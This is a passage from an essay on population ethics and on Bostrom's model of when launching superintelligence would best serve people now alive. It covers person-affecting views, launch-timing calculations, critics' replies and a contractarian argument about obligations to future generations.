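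Some philosophers accept such results. David Boonin argues that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody, even if it leads to a toxic leak that kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later. He admits that this is hard to believe but thinks every other solution is worse. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when we could have done something else that harmed nobody, violated nobody's rights and had no other moral flaw. Risberg objects in *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* that Boonin's reasoning would also allow us to create someone whose life is not worth living instead of a different person whose life would be good.

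Other philosophers revise the view. Parfit imagines Clare, who can either conceive a child now who will live to 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait, and Frick agrees. He thinks that when we choose which of two people to create, we have a reason to create the one whose life we can make go better. On his view, Clare is still free to have no child at all.

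### Whether extra lives can be neutral

Even if Frick is right about Clare, a more basic question is whether adding a happy person can be neutral, as Narveson's slogan suggests. Broome shows that this leads to a contradiction if "neutral" means "equally good". In the table below, four people already exist, and we can leave the world as it is or add a fifth person at one of two levels of well-being. (The numbers are illustrative.)

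| Option | The four existing people | The fifth person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 each | Never exists |
| B | 50 each | 60 |
| C | 50 each | 40 |

If adding the fifth person is neutral, B is as good as A and A is as good as C, so B is as good as C. But the same five people exist in B and C, and B is better for one of them and worse for nobody, so B must be better than C. To avoid the contradiction, we can treat at most one level of well-being as neutral. Adding someone above that level is then an improvement, as it is on a critical-level view.

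A defender of neutrality can answer that two options may not be equally good even when neither is better than the other. Broome mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving France to fight the Nazis. Perhaps neither choice was better, but they were not equally good, since a slightly safer route out of France would not have made leaving the better choice. If adding people is neutral in this looser sense, B and C can both be neither better nor worse than A even though B is better than C.

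But Broome argues that this looser neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real harms. Suppose a man will live to 80. We add a woman who lives to 40, which is neutral, so the world is no worse. Then we take 20 years from the man and give 40 to the woman, so that he lives to 60 and she lives to 80. This seems to be an improvement, so the final world should also be no worse than the first. The only changes from the first world are that the man has lost 20 years and a supposedly neutral person exists, so her existence has cancelled out his loss.

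Broome applies this to climate change, which will kill millions of people and change how many are ever born. A bigger change in population can cancel out more harm, so treating extra lives as neutral may prevent us from saying that climate change is bad at all. Extinction would change the population even more, so someone who treats extra lives as neutral in the looser sense may be unable to say that extinction is worse than survival, even though it would kill 8 billion people.

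In *Climate Change and Population Ethics*, Broome adds that many people who are attracted to neutrality also think extinction would be very bad, so their intuitions conflict. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009) replies that neutrality is defensible if interpreted correctly. Broome himself thinks it is a mistake to treat extra lives as neither good nor bad, but he allows that we may have no duty to create them. A couple might make the world better by having a child and still do nothing wrong by deciding against it.

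### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley challenges the claim about duty in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* (2024), where he divides person-affecting views into "narrow" and "wide" versions. If we must create one of two people, narrow versions say we may choose the one whose life would be worse, while wide versions, such as Frick's, say we have to choose the one whose life would be better.

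Against narrow views, Thornley imagines that we can create Amy at a well-being level of 1, or Bobby at level 100, or both of them at level 10. Each possible verdict has a drawback:

- If we may create Amy alone, we may leave her at level 1 when we could have raised her to 10 by also giving Bobby a good life.
- If we may create both, we may lower Bobby from 100 to 10 so that Amy can have a mediocre life.
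- If we may create only Bobby, the option of creating both has made it wrong to create Amy alone, even though creating both is itself wrong.

The last result resembles a joke in which the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry when the waiter says there is also cherry.

A defender of narrow views might accept this last result, because new options do sometimes make old ones wrong. In an example of Parfit's, you may either refuse to risk your life to save a stranger or take the risk and save him. But if you could save two strangers at the same risk, it would be wrong to take the risk and save only one. Thornley's case is odder because the added option is one that nobody should choose.

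Against wide views, he imagines two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy at level 1, and pulling the second later prevents Bobby from existing at level 100. If the levers are tied together, we have to choose between Amy and Bobby, so on a wide view it is wrong to pull them. If the levers are separate, each pull seems permissible on its own, because we may create Amy and we don't have to create Bobby. Defenders of wide views must therefore say that whether we may prevent Bobby's existence depends on whether the levers are tied together, or on whether we created Amy earlier, perhaps decades ago. Neither fact matters to Bobby, whose existence is the only thing still undecided.

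Thornley concludes that, other things equal, we have to create people who would have good lives, and that governments should probably do more to prevent extinction. His argument leaves open how strong the duty to create people is, so someone could accept it and still think that a future life counts for only a thousandth as much as a present one. But with 100 trillion future people, even that weight would justify a year's delay for a very small reduction in risk.

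In a paper on fission, Thornley raises another objection to person-affecting views by imagining that one person could split into several. Splitting one very happy person into a million barely contented ones might create nobody new in the relevant sense, so defenders of these views could still face a version of the repugnant conclusion. Thornley argues that they must either accept problems of this kind or give up much of what makes their views person-affecting.

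### A thousand years without children

Parfit submitted "Future People" to a journal on 1 January 2017, the day before he died. The paper opens with a choice similar to one that superintelligence might offer. People discover how to live for a thousand years, but doing so would make them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they have all died.

Nobody in this story has a complaint, since everyone got what they chose. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, this ending is no worse than a future in which humanity survives for a billion years. Parfit thought this was deeply mistaken. He thought the end of history would probably be very much worse than our successors' survival, because they could achieve so much in that time. He also thought it would be similarly wrong to increase or ignore existential risks.

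Parfit once tried to solve the non-identity problem with impersonal principles, but in this paper he calls that a bad mistake. He now starts from the idea that existence can benefit people. Having friends is good for you in itself, not only because having none would be worse. In the same way, Parfit argues, a life worth living is good for the person who has it, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. One outcome can then be worse than another because it benefits people less. On this view, the cheap energy policy was wrong because, although it was not worse for the people who died in the floods, it gave them much less than the expensive policy would have given the different people who would have lived instead.

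Parfit's final proposal is the Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle. Under this principle, one outcome is better than another in one way if it gives people more benefit in total, and in another way if it gives each person more. Parfit compares a million people at level 1,000 with 100 billion people at level 1. The larger population has 100 times as much well-being in total, but each person in the smaller one has 1,000 times as much. Parfit judges the smaller population better because he thinks the benefit to each person matters more. His principle therefore does not directly imply the repugnant conclusion, though he admits that more complicated arguments might still lead to it.

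Parfit doesn't apply this principle to his opening example. Suppose 8 billion people each live for a thousand years, for a total of 8 trillion years of life. If they had instead lived ordinary lives and had children, 100 trillion people might have followed, living 80 years each, or 8,000 trillion years in total. The long future is 1,000 times better in total, but the thousand-year lives are about 12 times better for each person. Parfit gives no formula for weighing the two, but his verdict seems reasonable in this case.

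The answer changes if humanity's future would have been short anyway. At Thorstad's risk of 20% per century, the expected number of future people is only about 40 billion, and they would live about 3.2 trillion years in total. Choosing the thousand-year lives would then be better both in total and for each person. Parfit's case against ending history therefore depends on how long history would otherwise last, or on future people having much better lives than ours.

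Parfit also leaves some room for favouring people who already exist. In one example, Jack is 70 and about to die. We can either give him one more year or ensure that the next person to exist is someone who will live to 80 instead of someone else who will live to 60. Parfit thinks we might be right to save Jack, even though the other choice would make things go better, just as parents should save their own children before a larger number of strangers. But he warns that if every generation favours itself, the generations together might wreck the Earth.

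### What each version implies about extinction

For presentists, extinction is bad only because of what it does to people alive at the time of the decision. It kills them and may destroy things they care about. Necessitarians also count the deaths of children who would be born before the catastrophe whatever we decided. Actualists count everyone alive when the catastrophe comes, but not the generations who would have followed, because those generations never exist if the catastrophe happens.

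Narrow and wide views in Thornley's sense have the same result. Frick's account gives us a reason to make sure any future people have good lives, but the well-being they would have is not a reason to make sure they exist. If we add the asymmetry, extinction may even be less bad than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents some miserable lives.

This view is hard to reconcile with the common belief that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) examines the philosopher Jeff McMahan's attempt to explain that belief. She accepts three of his points but argues that his explanation also needs a fourth, which is closely connected with the asymmetry and which he has not established.

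Unlike the other views, Parfit's principle treats the creation of a happy person as an improvement. It therefore implies that if humanity would otherwise have a long and happy future, extinction would be bad mostly because the people in that future would never exist.

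## Bostrom's calculation of when superintelligence would best serve the living

If only people alive now count, the best time to launch superintelligence is the one that gives them the longest and best expected lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to work out when that is. He begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching, then adds complications one at a time. He leaves out future generations, along with what he calls "arcane" matters such as aliens, infinite ethics and the moral status of digital minds, and he advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers.

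Bostrom does not endorse this way of deciding, all things considered. He told readers who objected to it that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or one party in a "moral parliament" where rival moral theories each have some influence. He had also planned to work out what timing would be best for reducing existential risk, but left that for later work, which he admits he may never do.

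### Now or never

Bostrom starts by assuming that people alive now would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. The first figure is roughly world life expectancy at birth (about 73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The second is based on a constant risk of death of about 0.07% a year, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries.

Suppose a launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, and otherwise gives people these long lives. Launching then raises life expectancy if

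(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Launching superintelligence would increase the expected remaining years of people alive now if the chance of it killing everyone is below about 97%. With a 90% chance of killing everyone, a launch would still give people 140 expected years, 3.5 times the 40 they have now.

The threshold is high because superintelligence could give people 35 times as many years as they have left now. If it added only 20 years, (1 − x) × 60 would have to exceed 40, and the threshold would fall to 33%. Bostrom also allows for life being better after launch. If a year after launch were twice as good as a year now, the thresholds would rise to 98.6% for the 1,400-year life and 66.7% for the 60-year one.

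None of this determines how long to wait. A patient who must choose between a dangerous operation today and no operation ever should accept much worse odds than one who can have it next year.

The calculation also averages over everyone alive. If half of humanity never got the new treatments, average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 720 years and the threshold for acceptable risk about 94%, but the excluded half would face that risk with no gain in life expectancy. One reader of Bostrom's paper imagined an extreme case in which only about 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. The average would rise by about four and a half hours, and a risk of more than about one in 80,000 would be too high. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but he leaves such questions out of the paper.

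### How long to wait

In the timing model, people die at a constant rate of one in 40 a year before launch and one in 1,400 a year after. Safety research reduces the risk from launching by a fixed percentage each year. For example, a risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The table gives the wait that maximises the life expectancy of people alive now.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
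|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years. A reader who rebuilt the model found that it should be about 31.4, and working through the equations confirms this.)

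It may seem odd that people should launch early both when safety research is going very well and when it is going very badly. A simple version of the model explains why. Let r be the current risk, k the fraction by which it falls each year, and m the fraction of people who die each year. Waiting a little longer reduces the risk at a rate of kr a year, and everyone alive benefits. It also costs lives at a rate of m a year, but those people lose their long lives only if the launch would have gone well, which has a chance of 1 − r. So waiting is worthwhile as long as kr is greater than m(1 − r), and the living do best to launch when

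r = m/(k + m)

If the risk falls by 1% a year, this threshold is about 71%. A starting risk of 50% is already below it, so launching at once is best, because many people would die during a wait that made the launch hardly any safer. If the risk falls by 90% a year, the threshold is less than 3%, but a risk of 50% gets that low in little more than a year. Long waits make sense at rates in between, when the risk falls fast enough to justify waiting but too slowly to reach the threshold soon.

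If the risk falls by 10% a year and one person in 40 dies each year, as Bostrom assumes, the formula gives a threshold of 20%. The threshold in his full model is 18.6%, because that model compounds the yearly fall and counts the years people live while waiting. This is why the table shows a wait of eight months, rather than an immediate launch, for a starting risk of 20%.

### Real death rates

The death rate of one in 40 is much too high for the next few years. It implies 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, when the real number is about 62 million, or roughly 0.8%. If we put 0.8% into the formula and keep the 10% yearly fall in risk, the threshold drops from 20% to about 7%. (This check is separate arithmetic and does not appear in Bostrom's paper.)

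The gap comes from treating the death rate as constant. A constant rate can match either the 40 years people have left or the number who die this year, but not both. People mostly die when they are old, so few of those alive now will die in the next decade and many more will die later. The model spreads the deaths evenly, which makes a short wait look about three times as deadly as it would be.

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in the model is eight months. With realistic death rates, which rise gradually as the population ages, the best wait is about nine years.

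Over very long periods, the model instead overstates survival. After a century, 8% of its original population would still be alive, when in reality almost nobody would be. Some of Bostrom's tables contain waits of 142 or even 825 years, which for people alive now are the same as never launching.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom next changes how much people value the years they might gain. The table shows two of his cases as he adds each assumption to the previous ones. In both cases, the risk falls by 10% a year.

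| What the model includes | Best wait, starting risk 20% | Best wait, starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| A 3% yearly discount | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | Launch now | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The discount represents people caring less about what happens to them the later it happens. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people have now are worth about 18. A successful launch would then give people less than twice what they already have, so the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. Because people have less to gain from a launch, they have more reason to wait until it is safe.

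Impatience can shorten the best wait rather than lengthen it if life after launch would be better as well as longer, because impatient people want the better life soon. In Bostrom's appendices, with a starting risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from low to high lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years when only the length of life matters. When life after launch is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

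Making the future even better has a limited effect on the wait, because it gives people more reason to hurry but also more reason to make sure they survive the launch. If life after launch were ten times as good instead of twice as good, the wait in the 50% case would fall from 6.7 years to 4.1, and no improvement would bring it below about 3.6.

The last row of the table takes people's caution about risk into account. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining life on heads and kills them on tails, even though it leaves their life expectancy the same. Bostrom represents this by making each extra year worth less than the one before, so ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise get 30 than to someone who would otherwise get 1,390. He tries two standard formulas and uses the one that better fits studies of people's choices about length of life. The other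 formula would shorten the wait in the 50% case by a year.

Even these cautious people would launch at a risk most of us would find frightening. In the 50% case, the risk is still 20.6% when they launch. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, they would launch at 47.9%.

### A pause once the system exists

So far the model treats all safety research as equally useful. Bostrom thinks researchers will learn much faster once they have the finished system, because they can examine it, test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow after the easiest problems are solved. In one scenario he divides the time after the system exists into four stages. The last column of the table applies his rates to a starting risk of 50%.

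| Stage | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study of the system | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | Keeps falling slowly |

Bostrom calculates that if the system is ready now, people alive today do best to launch it immediately when the starting risk is 1%. The best pause is 3.6 months at a starting risk of 5%, 1.3 years at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years at 80% or more.

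These pauses all end exactly when one stage gives way to the next, which makes sense because a sudden slowdown in research is a natural time to stop waiting. The length of the pause therefore depends largely on the schedule Bostrom assumed. If the period of fast progress lasted four years instead of one, the best pause could be years longer.

The same assumption leads to Bostrom's most controversial advice, which is to hurry before the system exists. In another scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year in the meantime. With a starting risk of 20% or 50%, people alive now would do best to skip all five years if they could, then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Hurrying helps them because a year of research reduces the risk more when it is done on the real system.

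Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it depends on the pause. If competition forces people to launch at once, they will have given up years of slower research without gaining the faster research that the pause would have allowed. Bostrom says the benefit of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results, but he doesn't put a number on the chance that they won't.

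Bostrom also considers a change in ordinary death rates at about the time the system becomes available. He thinks a sudden change would more likely be for the worse, since nearly superintelligent AI could spread bioweapons or set off a war, while new medicines take years to test and distribute. Doubling the death rate cuts the best pause for a 20% risk from 1.3 years to under seven months. If medicine instead gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old before launch, the best pause for a 50% risk grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to nearly 15 years if people discount the future only a little.

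### Launching when the tests look good

The earlier models assume that people know how dangerous the system is. In the last model, they know only that its risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, with each equally likely, so the average is 50%. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A dangerous system is more likely to fail a test, and people update their estimate after every result.

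The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing tests and hold it back if it keeps failing, rather than to set a launch date in advance. In the scenario from the table above, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

Testing can lead to a later, safer launch or an earlier, riskier one. In that scenario it delays the average launch from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. If research in the third stage reduces the risk by 10% a year instead of 5%, testing brings the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People in the model accept the extra risk because fewer of them die waiting. The overall benefit of testing is small, never more than 3.6%. However, Bostrom assumes that tests are infrequent and often miss danger, and better ones could help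 much more.

### Conflicts among the living

People alive today differ in how soon they should want superintelligence to be launched. The launch formula works for a single person if we replace the world's death rate with that person's own. Suppose the risk from AI is 50% and falls by 10% a year. A very old woman with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch now. A healthy 20-year-old should want to wait until the risk is below 1%, because she already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give everyone. She would accept more risk as she aged, but even at 40 she would do better to wait.

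Bostrom draws the same contrast without these numbers. He adds that people who are poor or miserable should also prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure, because they have less to lose if it fails and more to gain if it goes well. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest, and Bostrom finds that the younger populations of poor countries only partly make up for this.

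Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. Bostrom argues that this is a reason to launch sooner than his other models imply, because the people who would gain most from speed are often those with the worst lives. The argument depends heavily on the poor getting the new treatments. If they don't, an early launch exposes them to the same danger as everyone else for the benefit of people already better off.

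The answer also depends on who counts as badly off. An 85-year-old has little time left, but she has already had far more life than a child. Bostrom doesn't think this weakens her claim. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The 10-year-old has had less life so far, but that doesn't seem to give him the stronger claim, since both would die at the same age without the treatment.

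Bostrom takes more seriously the view that a life is complete at about 70, so that dying before then is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. On this view, the old gain little from superintelligence and the young could lose a great deal, so the best launch date would be much later. He suspects that people hold this view mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness. He cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health. The study shows that old people value the time they have left, but it can't show whether a person would still value her 900th year.

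Concern for other people might reduce these conflicts, since a grandmother may accept a delay for her grandchildren's sake. But her grandchildren may want superintelligence sooner for her sake, and Bostrom thinks the two effects roughly cancel out.

### How a pause could go wrong

All these models assume that somebody can choose the launch date, but nobody can. Bostrom also lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. A pause might come too early and discredit later ones. It might exempt the military, or move the work to countries and companies that take less care. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once the pause ends. Enforcing a worldwide ban might require a powerful authority that becomes tyrannical, and a temporary ban might become permanent.

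One reader replied that many of these dangers would arise only if a pause failed, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is true, but governments can only attempt a pause, and they have to consider what happens if it fails. The reader argued more convincingly about tyranny, pointing out that governments already control nuclear material without ruling the world. Bostrom calls the dangers "quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so we can't tell from his list whether a particular pause is worth trying.

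Bostrom is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to work on safety. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he says any such lead is currently a few months, shorter than the 1.3 years that is optimal in his model for a risk of 20% or 50%. A longer pause would require competitors to cooperate. He suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

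In Bostrom's basic model, the best wait gets shorter as time passes, because the risk keeps falling while the threshold stays the same. If the best wait is three years today, it will be two years next year. Another reader mistakenly argued that it would still be three years, and that the living would therefore never launch, because the calculation always starts afresh with whoever is alive. But Bostrom does see a danger of endless delay if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Each new group might prefer to wait a few more decades, even as the people they govern grow old and die.

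### The same argument in 2003

The conflict between speed and safety already appears in a short passage of *Astronomical Waste*, where Bostrom considers utilitarians who don't count the creation of happy people as a benefit. For them, extinction would be bad mainly because each of the 6 billion people then alive would lose about 40 years of life. He considers this loss broadly comparable to the harm from poverty and disease, so preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't override everything else.

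The stakes are higher if some people alive now might live long enough to share in the resources of space. Bostrom thought it unwise to put the chance of this below about 1%, and those people might gain billions of years of experience. Extinction would destroy that chance, but so would dying of old age first. Someone who cares only about the living therefore has to balance safety against speed, while someone who holds the total view should always choose safety.

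Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the new paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. The emphasis has changed, but Bostrom already advised person-affecting utilitarians to care about speed in the 2003 passage. The 2026 paper calculates how much speed is justified, and its argument requires only 1,400 years of extra life, not billions.

### What people care about besides years of life

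Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in the discussion under Bostrom's paper that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they understand. Kulveit thought Bostrom's comparison with surgery left out the patient's own wishes and handed the decision to a utilitarian planner.

Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but said that the wish for the world not to end belongs in the analysis of existential risk that he had postponed, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He said the surgery patient would still make the final decision, and that working out the benefits and drawbacks could help her decide.

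This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but not of using its results as advice. If people alive now care whether humanity survives them, a launch date that ignores this is not the best one for them, even if nobody else counts. Their wishes don't have to be very strong to change the best date. A reader reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait would reduce their life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

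So people alive now would lose surprisingly little by waiting far longer than the "optimal" time, even with the model's exaggerated death rate. Anyone who uses the model to argue for speed should also mention how little the living would lose from more caution.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, was harsher. He called it "deeply sociopathic" to decide as though future people didn't matter, and said that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. The second charge is partly wrong. A 0.1% chance of a 1,400-year life gives only 1.4 expected years, so someone with 40 years left should refuse that gamble. But a 5% chance gives 70. If our great-grandparents had faced that gamble and followed the now-or-never model, they would have taken it, and we would almost certainly never have existed.

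Bostrom replied to the first charge that governments usually act on an even narrower basis, since they care little about living foreigners. Habryka was right, though, that the paper often drops its own qualifications. It states unconditionally that surgery is the appropriate comparison. One version says it "becomes clear" that launching reasonably soon would lengthen our lives, while another says only that this "becomes plausible".

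### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several readers thought Bostrom had overlooked other ways to save the living. One complained that he models safety research in detail but never estimates the chance that ordinary medicine will slow ageing in the next few decades. Bostrom does include tables for a world in which death rates have already fallen, and in one example the rate of age-related decline is about to drop by 90%. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, and fewer would die during a 50-year wait for a safer launch than during a ten-year wait today. But his main results in effect assume that medicine won't slow ageing.

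Under the formula, if medicine halved the present death rate of 0.8%, launching would best serve the living when the risk reached about 4% instead of 7%, assuming the risk still fell by 10% a year. Even a moderate chance of such progress is therefore a reason to wait longer than the times given in the main tables.

A reader, quetzal_rainbow, proposed cryonics, which means freezing people when they die in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, death during a pause need not be permanent. Bostrom accepted that better cryonics or longevity medicine would justify a later launch. He thought there was a fair chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but noted that almost nobody signs up and that progress in longevity medicine has been slow. He added that AI short of superintelligence might speed up that research, and saw this as another reason to put any pause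 as late as possible.

### Outcomes that the model leaves out

The now-or-never model has only two outcomes after a launch, a very long life or immediate death. A reader called cousin_it pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled superintelligence, they might keep everyone else in servitude forever. Suppose a failed launch led to 1,400 years of misery, as long as the life that would follow a successful one, and a miserable year was as bad as a good year is good. The threshold would then fall from 97% to about 49%.

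Another reader pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to the certain death of a random 97% of people. Almost everyone would be horrified if someone offered to kill 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Yet the certain deaths are arguably better than the gamble, because 240 million people would survive and could have children and rebuild.

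Bostrom replied that the model was meant to show only that building superintelligence raises life expectancy if the risk is below 97%, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting technology advance, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. He also noted that some people object to outcomes in which a few live and most die.

The difference between killing people and allowing a risk matters, but it is less clear when a company knows that its own launch may kill everyone. The point about inequality is weaker, because if everyone dies the outcome is perfectly equal, and that is no reason to prefer it. His first reply is the best, and it means that it would be a mistake to quote the 97% as a level of risk that people ought to accept.

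### Consent

Häggström thinks such caveats are too convenient. He calls the passage that limits the paper to existing people a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom present a case for speed and then say he was only exploring one point of view. Bostrom states that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, but the phrase he offers as a rough summary, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is a recommendation, and readers will remember it longer than the caveats.

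Häggström also objects that the calculation can favour an immediate launch when the risk is as high as 95%. In the basic timing model, that happens only if waiting would never make AI safer. If the risk fell by even 0.1% a year, the best wait would be almost 17 years.

Häggström's more important complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. A heart patient can refuse an operation even if her surgeon has correctly calculated that it would lengthen her life. Häggström doubts that most people would accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

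Bostrom's answer to Kulveit also applies here, since we can ask what would be good for people without deciding who should make the choice. But the living disagree about how much risk to take, and the old and the young have good reasons to. Averaging their life expectancies can't settle whether some of them may impose that risk on the rest.

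## The case for a coalition of people now alive

People alive now disagree about how much risk to take, so a common policy on AI needs terms that old and young people could both accept. Contractarians think all of morality consists of such terms, which self-interested people would accept because each is better off with them. If they are right, the living may owe nothing to people not yet conceived, because those people cannot take part in any agreement.

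Contractarianism differs from a person-affecting view because a contractarian can admit that extinction would make the world far worse and still deny that anyone has a duty to future people to prevent it. There is no established name for the idea that living people form a group with shared interests and owe their first loyalty to one another, but "coalition of the present" describes it well enough.

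### An exchange on LessWrong

*Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, a LessWrong post, argues that people could lose control of the world to AI even if they owned everything at the start. Europe's landed aristocrats held most of the wealth and political power when the Industrial Revolution began. They lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years, partly because most of the new fortunes from factories and railways went to other people.

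One reader answered that a peaceful loss of control need not be bad. He argued that the aristocrats were individuals rather than a class with a single interest in keeping peasants down, and that many of them gained from industry. Another commenter challenged him with the theory that morality begins as a code a group invents for its members' benefit. The code sometimes demands sacrifices, but a good code is one that each member would have accepted at some point in her past.

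The commenter gave the example of a pledge to share with the poor. A young woman who doesn't know whether she will earn £100,000 a year or £10,000 should sign it, because sharing would hurt her less if she were rich than going without help would if she were poor. The commenter then complained that his opponent often defended a morality about AI that benefits nobody now alive, or nobody in his own coalition.

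The reply is apparently by Matthew Barnett, since the writer says he has argued for the practical benefits of giving AIs legal autonomy, as Barnett did in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He denied the charge, arguing that faster medical progress could save people alive now. He distinguished all existing humans from the human species, which also includes their possible descendants. He said he felt much more loyalty to existing humans and saw no strong argument for siding with the species instead.

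He also argued, against anyone who wants a larger coalition, that if morality is a bargain open to beings who don't exist yet, we have more reason to admit future AIs than unborn humans, because the AIs will probably be far more powerful.

Barnett regards morality mostly as an expression of his preferences about the world, not as a bargain. Earlier in the exchange, he said that basing morality on rewards sounded like disguised selfishness. So the argument for a coalition of people now alive combines the commenter's theory of morality with Barnett's loyalty to the living, and neither of them defends the whole argument.

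### Why the unborn cannot bargain

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume described the conditions that make rules of justice useful, which philosophers now call the circumstances of justice. Goods must be scarce enough for people to compete over them, but not so scarce that rules break down, as they might among the survivors of a shipwreck. People must care about others somewhat, but not so much that they would share everything anyway.

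They must also be roughly equal in power. Hume imagined living among rational creatures too weak to resist us or to make us regret mistreating them. He thought compassion would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them nothing as a matter of justice.

People who might be born in 2150 are even weaker than Hume's creatures. They cannot retaliate if the living launch a dangerous superintelligence in 2030, or repay the living for waiting until it is safe. They also cannot make or refuse an offer.

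David Gauthier built a moral theory on mutual benefit in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose two AI companies can each work carefully or rush. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 0. Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so two selfish companies will both rush and get 1 each.

Gauthier argued that a rational company would become the kind that keeps agreements with others of the same kind, provided companies can usually tell who will cheat. Two such companies would get 3 each. He thought the same reasoning could justify moral rules to people who care only about their own interests. He accepted that this justification left out animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth.

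With this theory behind it, the argument for a coalition of the present runs as follows:

1. A moral code is a set of terms that people accept because each of them does better with the terms than without.
2. A person has duties under the code only to those who can help her, harm her or bargain with her.
3. Everyone alive can do at least one of these things.
4. People not yet conceived can do none of them.
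5. So the living have duties under the code to one another, but not to future people.
6. So the living should launch superintelligence at whatever time they would agree on among themselves.

Members of the coalition may still care about future people. A grandmother might refuse any terms that put her great-grandchildren in danger. But those children would then be protected only as long as she wanted them to be.

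### Choosing without knowing your generation

The pledge to share with the poor appeals to the young woman because she doesn't know how rich she will be. John Rawls used similar reasoning in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *Protecting Future People's Future* (2024), Alemanno credits Rawls with the first systematic account of obligations to future people as a central part of a theory of justice.

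For Rawls, fair principles are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their own wealth, talents or generation. He assumed that the people choosing all belong to the same generation but don't know which one. They could then agree to save nothing for their successors, since no agreement can change what their ancestors saved. Rawls first dealt with this problem by assuming that people care about their descendants. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he asked instead what rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed.

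If every generation ran a 20% risk of extinction in return for large benefits to itself, humanity would probably die out within a few generations. If you didn't know which generation you belonged to, you would probably want a rule that forbids many gambles a coalition of the living might accept.

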